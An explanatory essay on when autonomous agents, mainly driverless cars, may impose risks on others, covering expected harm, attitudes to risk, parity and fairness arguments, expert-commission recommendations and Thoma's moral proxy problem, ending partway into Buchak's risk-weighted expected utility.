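# Machine risk-taking: when autonomous agents may accept risks on people's behalf

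## What a calculated risk is when a machine takes it

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that takes in information and acts on it without a person approving each step. Driverless cars are a familiar example. The philosopher Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, adds software that trades on financial markets and "nursebots" that must judge whether a patient's symptom warrants an alarm. None of these agents can predict outcomes with certainty. A driverless car, for example, may wrongly estimate where the van ahead will be in two seconds.

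A calculated risk is a chance of harm that someone knowingly accepts after weighing how likely and how bad the harm is against a benefit. People take such risks all day, mostly without doing arithmetic, but software needs the arithmetic or an equivalent, which its developers have to supply in advance.

A driverless car carrying one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a wet two-lane road. It can overtake now, follow at the cyclist's pace, or stop.

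- Overtaking means crossing the centre line. That exposes the cyclist, who may swerve round a puddle into the car's path, and it exposes the passenger and anyone coming the other way.
- Following mostly spares the oncoming traffic, but it keeps a heavy vehicle behind the cyclist on a surface where brakes work less well. If the cyclist falls, the car may not stop in time. A queue also builds up, and an impatient driver in it may try to pass both of them.
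- Stopping removes most of the danger to the cyclist and shifts it to the passenger and to whoever is driving behind, who may not expect a stationary car.

The passenger chose to ride in the car. The cyclist and the other drivers are bystanders, meaning people who did not choose to use the agent but are exposed to its risks.

### Expected harm and attitudes to risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five important technical meanings of the word "risk", among them an unwanted event, its cause and its probability. The standard meaning in many disciplines is the probability of the event times some measure of its severity, often the number of deaths. This usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, and several philosophers think it too narrow. Adding up probability times severity over everything that might happen gives the expected harm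 of an option.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, wrote the sum down for a car choosing between paths. The formula in Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, is:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible outcomes of one path, $s(x)$ is the severity of outcome $x$, and $P(x \mid X)$ is the probability of that outcome if the car takes that path. The car computes the sum for each path and compares the results. Goodall calls this a primitive form. He considers working out the possible paths, outcomes and probabilities the hardest part technically, and the severity function the hardest part morally, because someone has to rate a death, a broken leg and a dented door on one scale.

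Suppose, using invented numbers, that overtaking the cyclist carries a one-in-a-million chance of a head-on collision that kills two people. Following carries a three-in-a-million chance of a collision that kills one, and stopping a four-in-a-million chance of a collision that kills one. If we ignore injuries and damage, multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives an expected harm per million encounters of two deaths for overtaking, three for following and four for stopping.

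Whether overtaking is the right choice depends partly on the chooser's attitude to risk, which Thoma explains with money. Suppose someone can have either £100 for certain or a 50% chance of £300 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth £150 on average. A risk-neutral chooser considers only the average result and so takes the gamble. A risk-averse chooser gives up some expected benefit to make bad outcomes less likely or less severe, and may well prefer the certain £100.

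A person might take the £100 for either of two reasons. The first hundred pounds may be worth more to them than the next two hundred, because it pays the rent. They can then still be maximising expected value, measured in something other than pounds. Or each pound may matter equally to them, and they still dislike the prospect of ending up with nothing. Thoma calls this second attitude "pure" risk aversion. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice, an agent should maximise the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of the outcomes. Designers of artificial agents usually take utility to mean how far an outcome achieves the agent's goals. On that reading, the theory allows the first reason but not the second.

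With the invented numbers, risk-neutral software overtakes, and the case for overtaking is stronger if the passenger's time also counts. Risk-averse software might follow instead, accepting one more expected death per million encounters so that no single encounter can kill two people. "Risk-averse" has a narrower meaning here than its everyday sense of "careful". The risk-averse policy kills more people on average, so the case for it has to rest on how bad it would be for two people to die in one encounter.

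In real decisions, nobody has the exact probabilities. Decision theorists call a decision one "under risk" when the probabilities are available and one "under uncertainty" when they are missing or incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the only clear-cut cases of known probabilities involve things like fair dice and coins. The probabilities of road crashes are much harder to know. In *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, Goodall (2016) writes that the typical American driver crashes about once every 160,000 miles. He expected that even with a huge amount of driving data, it would take some time to produce plausible crash probabilities for each of the many possible situations. A figure for "overtaking a cyclist on this kind of road in the wet" would be an estimate with a wide margin of error. The sum still helps to compare options, but it can look more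 precise than its inputs.

### Why no option is free of risk

One might hope to avoid all this by building a car that takes no risks. The obstacle is the time that a vehicle needs to stop. At 100 km/h a passenger car needs three seconds and a loaded tractor-trailer eight, as Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, notes. With steady braking, that works out at roughly 40 metres for the car and 110 for the truck. To be truly safe, the vehicle would have to predict accurately what everyone nearby will do over that time, and Goodall says that this is simply not possible when vehicles travel so close together. (In Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, he makes the same point for six seconds ahead, about the time that a person riding in an automated car needs just to take in the situation before taking over.)

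In robotics, an inevitable collision state is a position and motion from which every possible next move ends in a crash. A robot in a controlled space can check its planned path and avoid all such states. On a public road it can't, even with perfect sensors, because a driver, pedestrian or deer may do something that makes a collision inevitable. The best the software can do is model how others are likely to behave and keep the probability of entering such a state low.

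Better engineering would prevent some crashes but not all of them. Goodall describes a flawless automated car waiting at a red light, with other vehicles on every side, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car has full knowledge of its surroundings and reacts instantly, but the truck still hits it. Even if automation replaced every human driver, crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals could still happen. Goodall cites figures showing 256,000 crashes involving animals in the United States in 2000.

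Extreme caution creates its own dangers. Some drivers approach a stopped queue at high speed and swing into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until they turn, the manoeuvre looks exactly like the start of a rear-end collision. A car that had to guarantee safety would take evasive action against many such drivers every day, which Goodall calls impractical and dangerous. Similarly, if the car behind the cyclist brakes hard at every wobble, it endangers the people following it.

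A car can avoid every chance of harm only if it stays "safely parked at the dealership", as the urban planner Loro writes in *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* (2016). Even a car limited to 10 mph might occasionally hurt someone, and most people would accept a somewhat higher risk, for themselves and for others, to get around faster. So a working vehicle can't follow a flat rule against ever harming anyone. Goodall observes that a car following that rule literally might not shift into gear. The open questions are how much risk to accept, for whom, and who decides.

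### Three levels of decision

Someone who drives her own car decides for herself whether to go out in bad weather, how fast to go, and when to pull out. With a driverless car, different parties make these decisions, and they have different information and very different amounts of time to decide.

Designers and regulators decide first. They set the risk limit, the most risk that the agent's operation as a whole may cause, for example in deaths per hour of driving. They also set the mission scope, meaning the tasks, places and purposes for which anyone may use the vehicle, and the operational design domain, meaning the road and weather conditions in which it may drive. They have crash statistics, test results and months or years to decide, and they can consider thousands of similar encounters at once, but they know nothing about this particular cyclist. Loro thinks people judge the machine's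 choice more strictly than a driver's because a programmer has plenty of time to consider what the car should do, while nobody can compare moral principles in a split second.

Engineers therefore settle much of what looks like the car's own judgement before the trip begins. For example, a car about to cross a double yellow line, which marks a no-passing zone on American roads, will rarely be certain that the road ahead is clear. Its confidence level might be 98 percent or 99.99 percent. Goodall points out that engineers must decide beforehand how high that level has to be, and whether a fallen pedestrian justifies a lower one than a plastic bag does. If the estimates are accurate, crossing at 98 percent confidence means being wrong once in 50 crossings, compared with once in 10,000 at 99.99 percent.

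A system that learns to drive from data may have no such threshold in its code. Loro argues that the car's choices still imply an ethical valuation, even if its programmers don't know what rules it follows. People then have to do the deliberate weighing when they choose the training data, what the training rewards, and the tests the system must pass before release.

The operator, usually the company that runs the fleet, next decides whether a vehicle should go out that day. It knows the forecast, the road closures, the state of the tyres and the data from its other cars, and it typically has minutes or hours to decide. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets and the company suspended its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. No single car could have made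 that decision, because each had information only about its own junction. The episode also shows that a stationary car can cause problems for other road users.

The machine decides last and most narrowly, choosing whether to take a particular gap at a particular speed. It has the most recent information of the three, such as the cyclist's distance and path and the speed of the oncoming vehicle, and between a fraction of a second and a few seconds to use it. It still lacks some of the information it needs. Robohub's *slow down that runaway ethical trolley* asks how an automated vehicle could immediately know what another driver will do, or how many people are in the next car.

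For the car on the wet road, engineers decided long ago whether it may cross the centre line in rain and how much clear road it needs to do so. The operator decided this morning that the rain was light enough. The car measures the gap and checks whether it meets the requirement.

### Accepted risks and unnoticed faults

Some crashes are failures rather than calculated risks that went badly. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The system could not recognise all pedestrians, and the operator was probably distracted by streaming video, according to investigators' documents described in Schneier on Security's *NTSB Investigation of Fatal Driverless Car Accident* (2019). Software that does not recognise a person as a pedestrian cannot properly weigh the risk to that person. The Tesla crash of May 2016, the first known death in a car that was controlling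 its own steering and speed, seems to have been similar. Loro sees no dilemma in it, only a failure by the car's Autopilot system and its driver to slow down for a truck turning across their path.

Goodall cites a list of four causes of collisions: hardware failures, software bugs, perceptual errors and reasoning errors. The first three can produce harm whose risk the machine never assessed. Some reasoning errors, though, involve a risk that it did assess. A car may correctly identify a pedestrian on the pavement and estimate a low chance that she will step out, and she may step out anyway. This is a calculated risk with a bad outcome, unless the estimate was poor, in which case the car miscalculated the risk.

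The three levels complicate this further. The car doesn't choose to fail at detection, but the engineers who release it know that some detections will fail, and they may have measured how often. They took a calculated risk if they weighed that rate against the benefits and went ahead, but not if nobody measured it. The Tempe documents also describe lax corporate governance, which suggests that nobody did, though it doesn't prove it.

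The outward event also doesn't show which kind it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a driverless Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was loading pupils on 12 January 2026. Without the vehicle's records, a bystander could not have told whether the system missed the bus's signals, applied the wrong rule, or acted on bad information from elsewhere.

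A crash eleven days later falls between the two kinds. A driverless Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica at drop-off time. The child had minor injuries. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the system detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. Waymo says that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so if the model is right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driver.

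As far as anyone has reported, the car did not fail to notice the child. But the comparison is with a human "in the same situation", and if that means starting from the same speed, it ignores whether a careful driver would have passed that SUV more slowly. Loro had described nearly this case a decade earlier, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on a narrow street and the car could simply have braked if it had been driving more slowly. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is asking about the same thing. Its notice *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says that investigators will consider whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and will examine how Waymo intended its system to behave in school zones. Those questions concern the car's speed before there was a child to detect, and the people who had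 judged that speed acceptable.

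## Deciding whether a machine may put people at risk

Whatever the car behind the cyclist does, it puts somebody at some risk. A regulator who licenses the car therefore allows a machine to endanger people, most of whom have never dealt with the company that built it. The usual case for allowing this compares the machine with human drivers:

1. People may impose the ordinary risks of driving on one another.
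2. A machine that imposes no more risk than a human driver, for the same benefit, makes nobody's prospects worse.
3. If people may impose a risk, and replacing them with a machine makes nobody's prospects worse, the machine may impose that risk too.
4. So a machine that imposes no more risk than a human driver may drive.

This is a parity argument, an argument that one party has a permission because another party already has it. Most of the philosophical objections concern the third step, which often goes unstated. The first two steps also have problems.

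### Testing the steps

Almost everyone accepts that people may drive even though it puts others at risk, but only if they are licensed, sober and attentive. A drunk driver has no right to impose that risk on a cyclist. Crash statistics for human drivers include drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers, so a machine that only matches the human average is more dangerous than a driver who meets these conditions.

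Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful drivers cause four deaths per billion kilometres, while the average for all drivers is six. A car that causes five is safer than the average, but it imposes more risk than careful drivers do. A defender of the argument can answer that the car would replace drivers as they are, reckless ones included, and that five deaths are better than six. That seems right, but it is a different argument. It rests on an improvement, and no longer on a permission that the machine shares with a careful driver. (How far below the human average the limit should lie is a question for "Setting the overall limit on risk".)

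The second step holds only if nobody's prospects get worse. A fleet could reduce total deaths from 100 to 80 a year while deaths among cyclists rose from 10 to 15, making the cyclists' prospects worse. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the report of an expert group that advised the European Commission, recommends that no category of road user face more risk of harm from automated vehicles than from a benchmark based on conventional driving.

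The condition "for the same benefit" can also fail. Suppose an automated car is half as likely as a human driver to hit a cyclist each time it passes her, but cheap rides triple the number of cars that pass. Her yearly risk then rises by half, even though each pass is safer. The count should also include risks that the car leads other people to take. According to *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, a car that aimed at absolute safety might tempt other drivers into risky overtaking.

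In 2020, Bonnefon and colleagues warned that conclusive injury and fatality rates for automated cars might take decades to collect, because injuries and deaths are rare, there were few automated cars, and many crashes go unregistered. Companies also tend to test in good weather, and drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways, where there are fewer collisions anyway.

That uncertainty is part of the risk the cyclist faces. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the dominant part of the risk for a non-expert. If there is a 10 percent chance that the car's estimated rate of five deaths per billion kilometres is badly wrong and the true figure is 30, the expected figure is 7.5, which is worse than the human average of six. A machine whose estimated risk is low may therefore fail the second step if there is little evidence for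 the estimate.

### What changes when a machine takes over

The third step assumes that only the size of each person's risk matters. Four objections are each based on another factor that changes when software replaces a driver.

One consideration is consent, which bystanders such as the cyclist never gave. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy, treats consent and informed consent as factors in whether a risk is acceptable, separate from its seriousness and probability.

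The cyclist didn't agree to the risk from human drivers either. If every bystander had to consent individually, a single refusal could stop all traffic, automated or not. Her use of the road is weak evidence of consent, since she may have no other way to get to work. Ordinary driving goes ahead without individual consent, so the lack of it can't be an objection only to machines.

Part of the objection still holds. Traffic law developed around human drivers, and voters have had some say in it. A company that puts an experimental car on the road makes a new decision on everyone's behalf. Bonnefon and colleagues want regulators to require stages of testing, such as simulation and proving grounds, before a car reaches open roads. They also want measures such as a safety driver or limits on where the car can go, to protect road users who don't know about the test. They repeatedly call for public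 deliberation, which would give the cyclist a share in a collective decision but not a veto.

The second objection is premeditation. Goodall imagines a lawsuit in 2034 over the death of a drunken man who fell from the pavement in front of a driverless car. The car had no time to brake, but it could have swerved across the double yellow line into an empty driverless vehicle. The family's lawyer asks the lead software designer why it didn't. Courts do not ask human drivers this about the last moments before a crash, because the driver panicked or acted on instinct. The designer cannot give that excuse, and the car recorded the alternatives it evaluated.

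Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of experts appointed by the transport minister, observed that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. A court judges culpability afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account. The commission concluded that nobody can readily turn such judgements into general rules in advance.

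But the excuse of a split-second reaction explains why people forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way, not why she was allowed to drive. Society had already decided to allow driving, just as road authorities set speed limits knowing that some people will die at those speeds. Besides, an engineer who sets a passing distance accepts a small chance of harming people she can't identify, which is quite different from planning someone's death. So without the excuse of a split-second reaction, the risk needs a stronger justification, but it may still be permissible. The objection has more force against code that would select a victim in an unavoidable crash, which is the case that concerned the commission most.

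A third worry is that nobody will answer for the harm. Google accepted "partial responsibility" when one of its experimental cars hit a bus in February 2016, but Tesla accepted none after the fatal Tesla crash that May. Both companies promised to update their cars, as Nyholm (2018) notes in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, but a victim's family might reasonably want more than that.

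Bonnefon and colleagues describe how responsibility can get lost when each party involved can point to another. One company builds the car, a second supplies its digital systems, a third contributes the machine learning, other drivers' trips provide data, and several public agencies set standards and license drivers. The group therefore separates five meanings of responsibility: having an obligation, being disposed to fulfil it, having to explain what happened, deserving blame, and being legally liable. Each can be missing for its own reasons and has its own remedy. For instance, a no-fault insurance scheme can compensate an injured cyclist even if nobody deserves blame, and a company can have a duty to explain a crash for which it isn't culpable.

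The German Ethics Commission moves accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators, and the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. It compares collision-avoidance systems with airbags. A death caused by a faulty airbag remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk. By this reasoning, some deaths will be wrongs for which no one is liable. Human drivers also cause deaths without being at fault, so the problem is not new, but a death is harder to explain when a dozen parties contributed to it than when only one driver did. The parity argument therefore needs an extra condition, that before the car is released, identifiable people accept a duty to explain and compensate for any harm it causes.

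The fourth objection is about scale. Goodall discusses a 2014 Google patent for a car that shifts slightly within its lane, away from a large truck on one side and towards a small car on the other. This would hardly matter as one driver's habit, but it could have substantial consequences for people in small cars if all driverless cars did it. He also imagines software that sets a car's distance from pedestrians according to past legal settlements. If injured people in poor districts had settled for less, the car would pass closer to pedestrians there, even though no programmer intended it.

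Scale also changes how deaths are distributed over time. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal error on a given day. If the errors are independent, as they roughly are among human drivers, the expected toll is one death, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. If all the cars instead share a flaw that has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a fatal error in every car that day, the expected toll is still one death, but 10,000 people die if the flaw appears. A risk-neutral regulator would rate the two fleets equally, while a risk-averse one would strongly prefer the fleet with independent errors.

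The usual reply is that engineers can also correct the whole fleet at once after a crash, which nobody can do with human drivers. This is a real advantage, but an update can spread a new error just as quickly. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore apply their no-more-harm requirement to each new model or update, and do not accept an average over a developer's whole fleet as meeting it. The German commission regards automated driving as justifiable only if conceivable attacks, such as manipulation of the computer systems, would not do so much harm that people permanently lost confidence in road transport.

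### Hansson's criterion

The parity argument takes today's traffic as the standard, so if that traffic treats cyclists badly, a machine that treats them equally badly passes. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts instead from the person at risk. In his view, everyone has a prima facie moral right (one that holds unless something overrides it) not to be exposed to risk by others. This right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

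Hansson's criterion lies between two simpler views. An absolute right against risk would forbid all driving, since every trip endangers somebody. Adding up expected benefits and harms permits too much. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, under that method a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another, and the method makes no moral distinction between endangering oneself and endangering someone else for the same purpose. With enough passengers in a hurry, it would approve almost any risk to the cyclist. Under Hansson's criterion, the time saved for passengers isn't enough to justify the risk, because the system has to benefit the cyclist too.

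The criterion applies to a whole system because single manoeuvres would nearly always fail it. The cyclist gains nothing when a single car passes her, but she might gain from a system of cars that give her more room than human drivers did, carry no risk of drunk driving, bring her deliveries, and take her home when her bicycle breaks.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes a method that helps here. The analyst first sorts the people concerned into three roles, the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers, and then looks for combinations that are ethically problematic. One person can have several roles. In the cyclist's case:

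- The passenger is exposed to the risk and benefits from the trip. She decided to take it, though not how the car would drive.
- The company decides and benefits, but faces no physical danger.
- The cyclist is exposed, has no part in the decision, and may not benefit at all.

The combination of the last two is the troubling one, because the company makes the decision and profits from it while putting the danger on a cyclist who has no say and gains nothing. The company could reduce the cyclist's risk by programming the car to wait for a wide gap, or it could improve matters by giving cyclists' organisations a say in how its cars pass them.

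One difficulty is that the criterion, as stated here, doesn't specify a baseline. The cyclist may well be better off among careful machines than on a road full of human drivers, but she may not be better off than on a road without cars, especially if she never uses a car. If the baseline is human drivers, the criterion requires somewhat more than parity, namely fairness and an actual gain for the person exposed. If the baseline is a road without cars, the acceptability of much ordinary human driving is also in doubt, and so is the first step of the parity argument.

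### Prospects beforehand or harm in fact

Both the parity argument and Hansson's criterion depend on how a person's situation changes. That change can be measured either by each person's prospects before anything has happened or by how the people who are actually harmed end up.

Suppose a way of programming cars saves each of ten million people twenty hours a year but adds a one-in-a-million annual chance of death for each. Many people would accept that trade, and everyone may be better off if we judge it by each person's prospects. But about ten people will die each year so that the others can save twenty hours. If we judge the trade by who is harmed, we must weigh those ten deaths against a great many small conveniences, none of which matters nearly as much as a life.

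Those who judge by prospects can argue that the other view, taken strictly, forbids nearly everything that people do in large numbers. If ten deaths are expected, the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000, so some unknown person will almost certainly die, even though the same conduct by one driver would look harmless. Their critics can argue that prospects depend on ignorance. If the engineers learned that nearly all the added danger fell on people who cycle at dusk, it would no longer be true that everyone had gained, although nothing on the road had changed. A company that never broke its data down by type of road user could keep claiming that its system benefited everybody.

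The German Ethics Commission argued that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. It reasoned that such programming would have been in the interest even of those who later died, because nobody could identify them when the engineers wrote it. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers the overall risk of infection but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. It contrasted both with a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked aircraft, which Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on in 2006. Under that law, the state would have sacrificed particular innocent people to save others.

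The commission refused, however, to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several in an emergency. This is hard to reconcile with its first point. A human driver can favour a policy in advance and decide differently in a crisis, but the car follows code that engineers wrote beforehand. If they instruct it to hit as few people as possible, they lower everyone's risk when they write the instruction, but the car may later follow it by killing one person to save several. The commission acknowledged that it had reached no consensus on cases where several people are already in imminent danger, and it asked for more research.

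A car's rule for overtaking a cyclist can be judged by her prospects or by actual harm. If it is judged by her prospects, the rule has to lower her chance of injury over, say, a year of riding, or at least not raise it without giving her something worth having in return. If it is judged by actual harm, the designers need a justification they could give to her, or her family, if the car hit her. Saving the passenger forty seconds would be a poor justification. A better one would be that the car waited for a wide gap and followed a rule that had made all her earlier rides safer. The risk may still be acceptable on the second view, but mere convenience is a much weaker reason for taking it.

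### The comparison with trolley cases

Public debate has mostly concerned the narrower question of whom to save when someone must die. In the standard trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a typical car version, a car with five passengers must either hit an obstacle, killing them, or swerve onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian.

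Nyholm restates three reasons that he and the philosopher Jilles Smids gave in 2016 for not relying heavily on trolley cases. Only a few stipulated facts matter in a trolley case, whereas traffic is messy. Trolley cases also leave out moral and legal responsibility, which is among the central questions in real crashes. Finally, the chooser in a trolley case knows exactly what each option will bring, whereas a designer doesn't know which situations a car will meet and has to assess risks. The car behind the cyclist, for example, can only estimate whether she will swerve and whether something is coming round the bend.

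Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts that real driving involves uncertainty that trolley cases leave out, but denies that this makes the cases irrelevant. He uses expected utility theory, where utility is the moral value of an outcome and risk enters only through the probabilities. Trolley cases are meant to help with the utilities, and a designer needs some view about those however uncertain the outcomes are.

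In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A self-driving car could save them by accelerating into him, but that would kill him. If the car brakes instead, he will hit the pedestrians and they will die. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, even though more people would die, because killing someone differs morally from letting people die. If that is right, minimising expected deaths is the wrong goal for such a car.

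Keeling successfully rebuts the claim that trolley cases teach designers nothing. The reply is less useful for deciding whether a machine may take risks with people at all, because a trolley case begins when the vehicle is already out of control and someone has to die. Designers may also have fewer choices than the cases suggest. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given what a car could know in such a situation and how tyres grip during braking. Even so, Krügel finds that dilemmas whose outcomes are certain still predominate in the ethical discussion. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) defends comparing trolley cases with real crashes as at least indirectly useful, because listing the differences shows what matters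 in real crashes.

### What the two expert groups concluded

The German Ethics Commission's fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission opposed licensing automated driving unless it promised at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving. If the technology did reduce harm overall, the unavoidable remaining risks were no reason to keep it off the roads, and introducing it might even be an ethical duty. The commission had reservations about forcing people to use it. It said cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. In an unavoidable accident, they should accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people, and must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition. The commission also said that those involved in creating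 the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties", which applies to the cyclist if she counts as not involved.

The European group's standard is slightly less strict about total harm but stricter about how that harm is distributed. Bonnefon and colleagues require that automated vehicles decrease physical harm "or at least do not increase" it, and that no category of road user be worse off. Cleaner air or shorter queues therefore cannot make up for more injuries. Regulators may also require cars to behave differently around cyclists, for example by leaving them more space (see "Dividing risk between passengers and other road users").

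The group would let a car break a traffic rule for safety if it could explain its decision afterwards, but not for comfort or efficiency. If drivers may not cross the line on the wet road, the car could cross it to avoid hitting the fallen cyclist, but not to save its passenger time. Goodall had suggested the opposite, writing that nobody wants to follow a cyclist for miles because the car won't edge briefly over a double yellow line.

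Jean-François Bonnefon, who chaired the group, had earlier helped run the "moral machine" survey, which asked millions of people whom a car should hit. But his group's report treats such dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. The group accepts by default what a car does in a dilemma if the car followed the group's principles throughout the events leading up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. If the cyclist falls and the car can't stop, the group would therefore ask how closely the car had been following her.

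Two imaginary fleets show how far these positions differ. Fleet A causes exactly as much harm as human drivers now do, in total and to each kind of road user. Fleet B cuts total deaths by a third but raises cyclists' deaths by a tenth.

- The parity argument permits A if human drivers as a whole are the right benchmark, and rejects B because the cyclists' prospects have worsened.
- Hansson's criterion permits A only if traffic is already a fair system from which cyclists benefit. It permits B only if cyclists gain more from the fleet in other ways than they lose in safety, and if the arrangement is still fair to them.
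- Someone who judges by prospects beforehand accepts A, and accepts B only if cyclists get enough in return to make the bargain worthwhile for each of them.
- Someone who judges by actual harm asks in both cases for a reason that would hold up in front of the victims. For B the reason could be the lives saved, though some would answer that saving drivers cannot justify killing cyclists.
- The German Ethics Commission would not license A, which reduces no harm. B meets its test for total harm, but is hard to reconcile with its demands to spare vulnerable road users and not to sacrifice people who are not involved.
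- Bonnefon and colleagues would let A through as the bare minimum and reject B, however many lives it saved overall.

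## Deciding whose attitude to risk the machine follows

Two driverless cars could both meet the European group's standards and still behave differently behind the cyclist on the wet road. The one with risk-neutral software might overtake, while the one with risk-averse software follows. Neither car has its own attitude to risk, so someone has to choose one for it. That could be its user, the company that designs it or the regulator who licenses it, and the people it endangers may also have a claim to a say.

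### The moral proxy problem

Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. She defines a moral proxy as a machine that makes decisions on a human's behalf without bearing moral responsibility itself, and it is often unclear which human the machine is acting for. She uses "low-level agents" for users and anyone else who would have faced the individual choice without the machine, such as the driver who would have been behind the cyclist. She calls designers, distributors and regulators "high-level agents" because they can control the choices of many machines at once.

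Whose attitude to risk the machine follows determines how to pose the decision. A driver decides what to do about one cyclist, while a designer considers what will happen if every car in the fleet follows the same rule whenever it comes up behind a cyclist. Responsibility for harm is a separate matter. If a designer built in her best estimate of what users would want but gave them no control, the decision would follow their point of view, but she would keep most of the responsibility.

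Thoma argues that the two points of view can lead to different rules when outcomes are uncertain, so overtaking could be right for one car considered alone but not for a thousand cars in the same position. She supports this with two cases.

### The same choice, once and many times

In the first case, a computer-run rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, so risk-neutral software always takes it. Thoma thinks that many people, given time to deliberate, would choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. They could value every life equally and still choose it, out of the "pure" risk aversion described earlier. She adds a version in which the chance of saving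 three is only 34 percent. A risk-neutral centre still gambles, because the average is 1.02 people.

Suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once with a single rule, and the outcomes are independent. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer. The chance of that is about 0.04 percent. Thoma gives it as under 0.5 percent, which is correct but makes her case look weaker than it is. Always choosing the certain rescue would give up an average of 50 lives to avoid a very unlikely shortfall.

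In her 34 percent version, the gamble saves 102 people on average over 100 choices, but it has a 46 percent chance of saving fewer than 100. The chance of saving fewer than one person per choice is still about 8 percent over 10,000 choices, and it becomes negligible only at around 100,000. Repetition therefore takes far longer to favour the risk-neutral rule when the options' averages are close than when they differ a lot.

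In the second case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside, while a car with two people in it comes up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3 percent chance that the person trips into its path and dies. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 percent chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way. Staying means 0.003 expected deaths and changing means 0.002, so risk-neutral software changes lanes. Thoma expects that many people would choose to stay in the lane, to rule out killing two people.

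Over 100,000 independent encounters, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Staying has about a 0.14 percent chance of killing fewer than 250 (Thoma's figure, under 0.1 percent, is slightly too low), and changing has about a 0.7 percent chance of killing more than 250. Compared more directly, changing lanes has about a one in 10,000 chance of killing more people than staying would have.

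Thoma concludes that a machine standing in for its designer or regulator should be risk-neutral in single choices of this kind, while a machine standing in for its user may sometimes have to be risk-averse. In her view, the two conflict only when the choice is rare and serious for the individual. A driver who judges gaps in traffic thousands of times a year has some reason, even from her own point of view, to choose what works out best on average over the long run.

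Current engineering practice leans towards the designer's view. Engineers usually program or train a machine to get the highest expected score on an objective function, which rates outcomes by factors such as speed, fuel use and collisions. Thoma describes this as a tacit and largely unquestioned endorsement of the high-level answer.

### A formula for caution

A designer who wanted a risk-averse machine would need a rule for it to follow. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed one, called risk-weighted expected utility, which Thoma sets out in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). List the possible outcomes $o_1, \dots, o_n$ of an option $a$ from worst to best. Then:

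$$\mathrm{REU}(a) = u(o_1) + \sum_{k=2}^{n} r\!\left(\sum_{i=k}^{n} p(o_i)\right)\bigl[u(o_k) - u(o_{k-1})\bigr]$$

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the probability $p$ of doing at least that well. Expected utility theory uses $p$ itself as the weight. Buchak's formula uses $r(p)$, where $r$ is a function that runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If $r(p) = p$, the chooser is risk-neutral. If $r(p)$ is smaller than $p$, possible improvements count for less, so the worst outcome has more weight.

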